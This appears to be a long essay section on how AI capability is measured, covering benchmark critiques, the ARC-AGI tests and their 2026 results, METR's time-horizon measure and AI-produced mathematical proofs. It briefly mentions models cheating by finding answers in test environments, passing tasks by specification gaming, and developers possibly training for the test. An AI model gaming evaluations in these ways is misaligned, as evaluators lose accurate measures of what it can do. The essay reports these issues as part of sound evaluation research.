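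Even when the scoring rule explains a jump in scores, the danger can rise suddenly. If an attack needs ten steps and one mistake ruins it, exact matching is the appropriate score, and an attacker's chance of success really does go from 11% to 60%. Schaeffer's account can help evaluators anticipate such a rise, because a test that records progress on each step can show improvement while the score for the whole task is still near zero.

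### Fodor's argument and the later evidence

In early 2025, James Fodor made one of the fullest cases that benchmark performance is a poor measure of generalisable reasoning. He argues that companies and researchers gain attention and money from high scores, so they build models to do well on particular tests, which makes the tests less informative. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Fodor adds that designers rarely show that their benchmarks predict performance on useful work. They assume that a problem that requires intelligence from a person also requires it from a machine, although chess programs have long been a counterexample.

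Fodor found the newer, harder benchmarks only slightly better. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, human experts outdid non-experts by a wider margin on the hardest questions, whereas language models did about equally well on hard and easier ones. Fodor took this as a sign that models answer the questions differently from people. FrontierMath checks only the final answer, which a model could in principle reach by a clever guess.

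Fodor considered experiments that alter problems and studies of models' internals much more informative than benchmark scores, and they showed models relying on shortcuts. In one experiment, BERT, a 2018 model, was nearly perfect at logic puzzles generated in the same way as its training puzzles. Its accuracy fell close to chance on the harder puzzles when a different procedure was used to sample from the same set of possible puzzles. Fodor saw no theoretical reason why training on step-by-step solutions would fix this, and doubted that reasoning models had largely overcome the problem.

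The criticism of benchmarks has held up well. Bean and colleagues found the gaps in validation that Fodor described, and Desai and colleagues found tests whose labels don't match what they measure. The doubt about reasoning models has held up much less well, even on the kind of evidence Fodor preferred, because shortcuts tied to familiar questions don't explain several results. Most current models' accuracy no longer collapses on GSM-Symbolic questions with irrelevant clauses. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of a set of hard planning tasks even when the names were random strings. OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem, which had no existing solution to memorise.

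But Fodor's standard was robust reasoning, and models don't consistently meet it. For example, invalid premises in scientific tasks misled even GPT-5.6. Much of the dispute comes from combining two claims. The first claim, that high scores don't prove general reasoning, is still true. The second, that models lack general reasoning, was a reasonable reading of evidence from BERT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it is now too strong.

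Fodor also puts too much trust in failures on altered problems. These failures need validation as much as successes do, since a model that fails on distorted text may be unable to read it. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning assignments, models could submit many slightly different solutions and use the scores to improve them. Fodor rightly says that this doesn't show the abilities of a researcher, but the objection matters less for risk than for reasoning, because an attacker who can see whether each attempt worked could use the same method.

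### Scores that are too high or too low

Contamination, badly chosen questions and cheating, such as finding the answers in the test environment, can make a model look more able than it is. Other faults make it look less able. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 21.1% required a specific output format, which can itself be hard for a model. When Desai and colleagues ranked models on four benchmarks that accepted only exact answers, their ranking had a correlation of 0.25 with earlier published results, against 0.74 on the other benchmarks they could compare. They attributed the low correlation to differences in how the models formatted their answers, and excluded the four benchmarks from their main analysis.

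Too little reasoning effort also lowers scores. A tester who tried GPT-5 on long multiplications only at its minimum reasoning setting would have greatly underestimated what it could do. Scores also depend on the harness, as results on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 show, and on the number of attempts. Bean and colleagues describe an experiment by Phuong and others in which the best results came from outputs that the models rarely produced, so the models could do the tasks but were unlikely to succeed on any one try. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will probably fail in a single trial and look harmless, but in 100 independent attempts it succeeds at least once with a probability of $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4%.

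A dangerous-capability score that is too high produces a false alarm in a safety judgement. This has drawbacks, such as restrictions on a useful model, but further testing can correct the error. If people take the same inflated score as a reason to trust the model with medical or financial work, it can lead directly to accidents. An inflated score on a safety test is worse still, because it hides a problem that the test is meant to find.

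A dangerous-capability score that is too low gives false reassurance. This matters for regulation because, as Kearns notes, the European Union's AI Act allows benchmarks to be used in deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. One clean success under realistic conditions is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but to support the claim that it can't, an evaluator has to try about as hard as a capable attacker would, with good tools, long reasoning and many attempts. Even then, the result applies only to the model and harness tested, and someone may soon build a better harness.

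## One reasoning benchmark in detail: ARC-AGI from 2024 to December 2026

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI to make memorisation useless. He released the first version in 2019 with a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, and later co-founded ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests and pays for open-source solutions. The paper defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By that definition, a program that has played millions of chess games may play superbly without being very intelligent, because it needed so much practice to gain one skill. To measure intelligence, a tester has to set problems the system hasn't practised and see how little experience it needs to solve them.

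ARC-AGI's puzzles draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist and collide, or that a shape has an inside and an outside. Most hard benchmarks test expertise that few people have, while ARC-AGI collects tasks that are fairly easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize (2025) describes this as the opposite of what every other benchmark does.

### Three versions

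Each task in ARC-AGI-1 contains a few pairs of grids, with up to 30 by 30 coloured cells per grid. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. For example, enclosed areas might fill with yellow, or the largest shape might slide until it hits a wall. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each task has its own rule, so remembering other tasks shouldn't help, and the examples are far too few for ordinary training.

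This design kept scores low for years. The winner of a 2020 contest reached about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper describing the newest version. Larger language models did little better than smaller ones as long as they answered directly. In 2024 the best contest entries reached about 54% by training further on each puzzle's examples during the test. At the end of that year, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored much higher.

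ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules that combine several steps or depend on what a symbol stands for. People need about five minutes to solve one of its tasks, compared with 30 seconds for the older ones. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24%. By November 2026, the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 90%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

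ARC Prize doubts that these gains came only from better reasoning. The puzzles represent colours as digits. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or say which digit stood for which colour, yet the model's reasoning contained "Green (3)", which is the correct match. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. This can work even if no private questions leak, because with enough invented puzzles, some will resemble the private ones. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened to both versions, whether or not anyone intended it.

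ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static grids with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to find out by experimenting, then use that knowledge in later levels, which combine several mechanics. Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different, so that practice on the public games helps only to a limited extent. The designers required that random key presses solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

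ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stated at the launch on 25 March that "Humans score 100%". Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game if at least two of them finished every level. The 100% therefore means that some people solved each game, but a typical person would not solve them all.

### How the score works

For each level a model completes, ARC Prize compares the number of actions it took, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$:

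$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2, \quad \text{with a maximum of } 1$$

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores 25% for the level. At 100 actions the formula would give 1%, but in practice the testers stop a run at five times the human figure, so the model would score nothing. Because the ratio of human to model actions is squared, blind trial and error earns very little. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the last counts five times as much as the first, and a model that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

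A score therefore depends on how many actions a model takes, and is not the share of games solved. A model that finishes every level of every game scores 64% if it takes a quarter more actions than the baseline, and 25% if it takes twice as many.

The scoring rules have changed a little since March. The baseline was originally the second-best of the ten human players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The paper's April revision uses roughly the median among those who finished the level, which is easier to match. It also gives some extra credit for beating the baseline by up to 15%, although no game can score above 100%.

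### From below 1% to 100%

At the launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the leading models, at 0.37%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score. ARC Prize announced its year-end results on 4 December, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores of the newest models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's standard set-up | Provider's adapter |
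|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 4 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| 4 December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 4 December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Small differences between the early and late scores mean little, partly because ARC Prize reworded its standard prompt between them. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced a score of 1.5%, mentions a new version of the prompt that explicitly invites the model to pass information on to its next turn. But changes in wording or baseline come nowhere near explaining a rise from below 1% to above 60%. When GPT-5.6 came out in July, Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called its score of 7.8% both scandalously good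 and scandalously bad, and noted that if the trend continued, the test would be out of date by the end of the year. With the providers' adapters, the test was out of date by September.

### What went wrong in May

ARC Prize records every move together with the model's written reasoning, so its staff could look for the causes of the early failures. Their analysis, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, covers 160 replays from the two models. The staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

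The most common failure was to notice what a key did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to rotate a bucket and then dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 had found the rotating key by its fourth move and the dipping key by its sixth, but it never combined them. The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 thought a game about matching keys was Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted its moves testing that idea.

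Winning a level sometimes reinforced a model's mistaken idea of how the game worked. Opus 4.7 solved the first level of another game in 37 actions based on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character, an error the level was forgiving enough to allow. The next level required pushing objects into matching outlines, but the model kept clicking on targets because of the same false assumption.

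ARC Prize found that the two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory, often a false one. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but kept reconsidering and never turned it into a plan. The comparison isn't quite even, because GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the standard test and ARC Prize had to rerun it with a prompt that elicited explanations. Written reasoning can also omit what drives a model's choices, but in these replays the moves fit the mistaken theories too, so the diagnosis doesn't rest on the text alone.

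### What a harness keeps between moves

A language model has no memory between calls, and in ARC-AGI-3 every move is a new call. The model can use what it worked out earlier only if the harness sends it back in. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes in its replies, not the long reasoning before each reply.

The other set-up, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls the Provider Adapter, preserves that reasoning. The tester can't read it, but the provider's software can return it to the model at the next move. The adapter also uses compaction, which condenses the older parts of a long conversation so that it fits into the model's input.

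Suppose a model presses a key on move 12, sees an object turn, and rules out three explanations before settling on a fourth. If its notes contain only the conclusion, it has lost its reasons for rejecting the others. When something unexpected happens on move 30, it may test all three again. Each test uses actions, and the squared score heavily penalizes wasted actions.

The results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* fit this explanation well. They cover several settings for how much the model reasons before each move:

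| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard harness, more reasoning raised the score by 24 points and nearly halved the cost, because the model finished games in fewer moves. With the adapter, more reasoning made almost no difference to the score. Reasoning more at every turn can partly make up for the loss of earlier reasoning, but is unnecessary when the model has kept that reasoning.

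ARC Prize didn't originally plan to publish both numbers. At launch, it held that official scores would use no harness, since a truly general system shouldn't need outside help with a new task. The dispute began in July, after ARC Prize scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. OpenAI claimed that the model beat Opus 5 when run through OpenAI's latest API (the interface that lets other software call a model) with two additional settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were off limits, but that general settings a provider offers to all its customers were fair.

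Chollet had good reason to draw the line there. Human players remember their reasoning from one key press to the next, so the adapter removes a handicap that had nothing to do with the puzzles. The standard harness is still useful because it treats all providers alike, whereas differences between adapter scores may come partly from the providers' software. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapters. The adapter score is the better guide to what a system could do for a capable user, who would switch these features on.

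ARC Prize's case against specialised harnesses is a little weaker than it looks. Researchers at Duke University built one around Claude Opus 4.6 using three of the public games, then ran it on the rest. It raised the score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, while the score on another game stayed at 0%. Neither game was among the three used to build the harness, so it did carry over to one unseen game, although ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses don't. The experiment also shows that a model from early 2026 had no trouble reading the board or controlling the game. Much of what it lacked was a way to organise its findings. The Duke harness let the model write code to search its history of moves. In December, a team led by Alexis Fox, one of the harness's designers, won ARC Prize's award for best paper with a similar approach.

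### Better reasoning, or training for the test

ARC Prize takes the rise as a sign that reasoning in general improved. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the foundation credited Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning that let it explore and plan more independently. The model solved five public games that no model had solved before. It also translated a game into algebra and wrote down equations for its reflections, which ARC Prize hadn't seen a model do. GPT-6 Astra went further in September, describing the games as sets of logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of the board and plan ahead. Models had failed in May mainly because they couldn't turn observations into a compact and correct set of rules, but Astra did so on private games whose mechanics mostly don't occur in the public ones.

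The alternative explanation is that developers trained their models for this kind of game. The format had been public since March, and Anthropic hasn't explained where Opus 5's gain came from. The Decoder describes how such training could work without access to the private games. Annotators would label useful experiments and recoveries from mistakes in similar puzzles, and reinforcement learning would reward exploring, finding rules and correcting errors.

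The best evidence for this comes from Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. If Opus 5 had become much better at working out unfamiliar games, it should have improved about as much on Witness as on ARC-AGI-3. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller, and its score of 43.4 was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and the older Claude Fable 5. On a puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on data from the genre, though the results can't show what data Anthropic used.

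ARC Prize's own list of results suggests the same thing. On ARC-AGI-2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, they score 72.44% and 2.55%. A single general ability to solve new puzzles would be unlikely to produce such a gap. Different harnesses may explain some of it, and ARC-AGI-3 requires exploration, which the grid puzzles don't. But if exploration is a separate skill that only some developers have trained, the results support a more modest conclusion than a general improvement in reasoning.

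The two explanations are compatible, since practice on thousands of invented games could teach a model to experiment and revise its theories, habits that could be useful elsewhere. The human players had practice too, since many had presumably spent years with video games, where the first level is a tutorial and the keys move something. It is still unclear how far the skill extends beyond games. The Witness result suggests that for Opus 5 it didn't extend far, and that result is hard to dismiss, although it comes from one person's test and concerns a model that the leaders have since overtaken. Astra's near-perfect score on 55 games that its developers couldn't see is strong evidence that it can learn new rules within the format, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle an unfamiliar job in an office or a laboratory.

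### Fewer moves than the median person

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. This figure must come from the runs with the adapter, because a model that did so well with the standard harness would have scored far above 62.7%. No leading model could play the test in March. The ARC-AGI-3 paper defines beating the benchmark as matching human efficiency on private games the system has never seen, and Astra met that definition.

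The human figure, however, doesn't measure how well people can play. Participants received a fixed fee and $5 for every game they solved, with nothing extra for solving it in few moves. They had 90 minutes for a series of games, so it often made more sense to press a key and see what happened than to think first. The model could think for as long as its settings allowed, with no penalty to its score.

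The comparison reverses in favour of the human players when it counts money instead of moves. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game. The human players cost $13 to $21 per game, including the bonus, based on about nine games per session. Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency also covers time, computing and data, but ARC Prize deliberately reduced all of these to the number of actions. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that even a fair comparison of this kind describes only behaviour. Two players can take equally few steps and still learn different things about the game.

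### Why ARC Prize does not call this general intelligence

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A perfect score on the games would not meet that definition, because it would only show that a system can acquire one class of skills. The games exclude language and specialist knowledge, and a person can finish most of them in a few minutes.

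The foundation instead treats each version of the test as a measure of the "residual gap" between current systems and people. In 2025 it wrote that AI would be general once nobody could find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. When a system masters one version, ARC Prize therefore has reason to look for the next gap. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for the first quarter of 2027, will target what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

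ARC Prize announced this definition before any model had done well on ARC-AGI-3 and has kept to it, which answers critics who could accuse it of moving the goalposts. A weakness of the definition is that no test result can establish that the gap is zero. A result can only show that the people looking haven't found another gap, and ARC Prize decides where they look.

The foundation has also underestimated how quickly models can close a gap. Its April paper described reasoning models as tied to domains where they have plenty of knowledge and can check answers exactly, with limited ability to handle new domains. Less than five months later, a model had learned nearly all of the foundation's unseen games at least as efficiently as human testers. Even if training for the format explains much of that result, developers could presumably train for other formats too.

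A system also doesn't have to be general to do well on this benchmark. The winning entry in the 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3 was a small image-processing network that learned which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on a few hidden games, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) took the gap between it and human players as a sign that AI lacked autonomous learning. Tufa Labs, the company behind that entry, won the 2026 contest with 72.56%. Contest entries are built for the test and run offline under tight computing limits, yet the 2026 winner scored higher than GPT-6.2 Astra did with the standard harness, although on a different set of private games.

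## Long tasks and open research problems

Developers can train models for any puzzle format they know, including ARC-AGI's. Two other kinds of evidence are harder to prepare for. One is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in the hours a person would need. The other is performance on problems whose solutions were unpublished or undiscovered, so the model can't have memorised them.

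### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the first measure, the 50% time horizon, in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. When an agent completes a two-hour task, it usually does so several times faster than a person would.

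METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version of the task suite, which has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

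METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do it with the same instructions and tools as the models. According to a review by emptysqua.re, they earned extra for speed or success, and failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. It thinks these times are probably longer than a professional who already knows the project would need, so a two-hour task is better understood as one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates.

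Each model then makes six attempts at every task in a harness, and reviewers look for runs that passed by specification gaming. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon (the value of $t$ at which the probability of success is one half), and $\beta$ sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer.

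### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

METR also reports the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data, lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, the figures are about 17.4 hours and 3.1 hours.

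If a constant risk of error were the only cause, the $p^n$ rule would put the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% one. It is a tenth for Opus 4.6 and less than a fifth for Mythos Preview. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of a little over two hours. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model, so a model can fail at quite short tasks while completing some long ones.

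The gap widens quickly at higher reliability. Extending the fitted curves to 99% gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 20 seconds and Mythos Preview one of between three and four minutes. These numbers are only illustrative. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Horizons at this level matter more to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised than to someone who can check each result and try again.

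### A fast trend near the end of its scale

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in early 2025, and METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, which means doubling in less than four months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. Metavert extends the trend to week-long tasks by late 2026 and month-long ones by mid-2027.

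METR's tasks can't test that forecast. In a progress report, METR (2026) says that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. A larger set followed in January, but METR (2026) acknowledged that it still had relatively few tasks the newest models couldn't do. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the 50% figure for Mythos Preview is in that range. The latest entry in METR's update log is from May 2026, well before the release of the models that mastered ARC-AGI-3.

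Because the models fail so few of the tasks, estimates of the longest time horizons have wide margins of error and depend heavily on the statistical method. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, with Opus 4.6 falling from about 14.5 hours to 12. This hardly affects the trend, since horizons growing tenfold a year would make up a 20% reduction in about five weeks. But a lead of an hour or two is weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

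A more serious problem is how clean the tasks are. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when their work was scored as a whole rather than by an automatic check. A program can pass every test and still be one its owners would refuse to use. METR found similar growth in other domains, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to the way people share the chart, often to suggest that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR's own description of its tasks doesn't support that reading. The time horizon is good evidence of rapid progress at well-specified technical work, but weak evidence about most other jobs.

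### Faster progress at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR researchers worked inside Anthropic, where they interviewed staff and had access to data on training, computing and unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on the company's index of benchmark scores (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

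METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of it, with great uncertainty, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Human researchers still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, staff guessed that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these guesses very little weight because staff made them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

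If the estimate is right, it strengthens the premise that models will become broadly competent within a few years, because better models would be speeding up the development of their successors. But the index combines benchmark scores on tasks that are easy to check, so it shares the weaknesses of those benchmarks. METR says that the index may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Further automation could instead make the estimate too low. METR saw no major obstacle to another year of progress but wasn't confident about this.

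Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and the pace otherwise didn't change. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz finds the report alarming and unsurprising. A more cautious reader can accept that progress has sped up and still regard the factor of two as provisional.

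### First Proof

Mathematicians set up a project called First Proof to test AI for themselves. It uses problems that researchers came across in their work and have solved but not published, so the organisers have a correct proof to compare with. In the pilot round of February 2026, public models confidently offered proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI thought an unreleased model had solved at least five or six, but its staff had worked with the model, and experts soon found a possible gap in one proof.

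For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran all the tests themselves. The contributors first tried their problems on several public models, under terms that stopped the providers from keeping the text, and the models solved none of the ten final problems. Four systems then attempted the problems with a 24-hour limit and no human help. Thirty specialists refereed the anonymous answers much as they would for a journal. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or had only errors that any competent colleague could fix.

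Seven of the problems received a passing answer from at least one system. The best system, ProofCouncil, came from a team led from ETH Zurich and let OpenAI's model consult models from Google and Anthropic. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives its score as six or seven, because some answers fell on the border between minor and major errors. A third round followed in October, with new problems and newer models. First Proof (2026) reported that each of the ten new problems was solved by at least one system.

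| Round | ProofCouncil | Cost | OpenAI's model alone | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 6 or 7 of 10 | About $3,200 | 4 or 5 of 10 | $117 |
| October 2026 | 9 of 10 | $1,888 | 7 of 10 | $36 |

The June answers are useful for studying recombination because the contributors had recorded in advance what was new about each problem. Richard Schwartz had recently proved how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width, and his problem extended the question to surfaces made of stretched triangles. Three systems solved it, all by translating his published proof. One copied his terms and labels without citing him, which Abouzaid and colleagues say would count as plagiarism in a human author. But on a problem about randomly disturbed heat flow, which had taken its contributors four or five weeks, one system found a correct proof that differed from theirs and impressed the referees. No system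 made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

The failures were hard to spot. Answers often explained routine steps in great detail but dismissed the difficult one as a "standard argument", or cited a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. Mohammed Abouzaid told Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* that a main finding was that the solutions are hard to check. In October the organisers introduced negative marks for wrong answers, to encourage systems to submit no answer when they had no proof. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Siege, Anthropic's entry, left some problems blank.

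The October round also included a system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. The system cost about $2,000 to run, and every answer had major errors. The referees judged it generally weaker than OpenAI's best model of December 2025. Downloadable models had been about four months behind on general benchmarks, so those scores may overstate what someone can do at the research level with a model whose safeguards they have removed.

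### Problems nobody had solved

First Proof's problems had human solutions of at most a dozen pages. In early October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 problems that had no human solution. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the collection in *On mass-produced math*. By OpenAI's count, the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, accompany 42% of the results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

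One paper in the collection concerns a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can determine if any given equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. The version for fractions stayed open because nobody found a suitable formula for picking out the whole numbers among the fractions. Such a formula would have extended the 1970 result to fractions. OpenAI's model wrote a 62-page proof that doesn't use one. The proof depends on two other new results from the collection, which Leech and colleagues listed as unconfirmed.

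Another result in the collection concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The primes thin out at a predictable average rate, and the hypothesis limits how far the true count strays from the prediction. Riemann linked the count to the points where the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that all of these points, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. For primes up to $10^{16}$, this limits the error to something like $10^{14}$, whereas the full hypothesis would limit it to about $10^8$.

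On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the work began in earnest on 6 October. Alpöge set the direction, and the two tried several approaches before a combination of methods led to the breakthrough on 15 November. A day later they had proved the generalised version for a family of related functions. Claude supplied important ideas for combining the methods, some of which are outside Alpöge's field and which he doesn't yet fully understand. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", in a note quoted by Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

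The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. A checker can confirm that the code proves its stated theorem, but someone still has to confirm that this is the intended theorem. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the statement matched the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Separate checkers also accepted the proof, one of them in just over three minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release.

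Menow's *Claude face à Riemann* adds that Alpöge described a research collaboration and published nothing that would let an ordinary subscriber repeat it. The result therefore shows what Claude and an expert could do together in six weeks, but is weaker evidence of what Claude could do alone.

### What remains of the claim about recombination

These proofs show that a language model can solve a problem even when its training data contain neither a solution nor a close relative of one. Nobody had a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, though generations of specialists had looked for one. The proofs therefore refute one version of the claim that language models only recombine what they have seen. They also make François Chollet's older view, that language models can't solve anything truly new, untenable in mathematics.

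They may instead mean that the methods being combined are old, which is partly true. HeadTopics describes the Riemann proof as a new combination of existing methods, and OpenAI's paper on the zeta function presents its main contribution as making two known methods compatible. But much of human mathematics also combines existing methods. Since recombination can settle a question that had been open for 167 years, calling a model's work recombination doesn't show what the model can't do.

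The number of attempts doesn't explain the results either. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's 372 results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, too little to run the groups of 10,000 agents used in some earlier work. The zeta result was an exception and probably took far more. But even a large search needs promising ideas to try, since random text practically never contains a proof.

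The proofs don't show whether models can decide what is worth proving. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as writing proofs, and they know of no experiment that would measure this ability. In the case of the Riemann hypothesis, a person chose the question and stated it exactly in 1859.

### Cheap checking and missing failures

Mathematics also suits these systems because a proof checker is fast and exact. By contrast, the 30 referees in June had to read 39 answers by hand, and in February eight of ten proofs presented with confidence were wrong. Without a way to check them, the two correct proofs would have been of little use. Some dangerous work, such as searching for cryptographic weaknesses, is similarly easy to check, but feedback on a plan to manipulate an election or culture a pathogen is slower and less certain.

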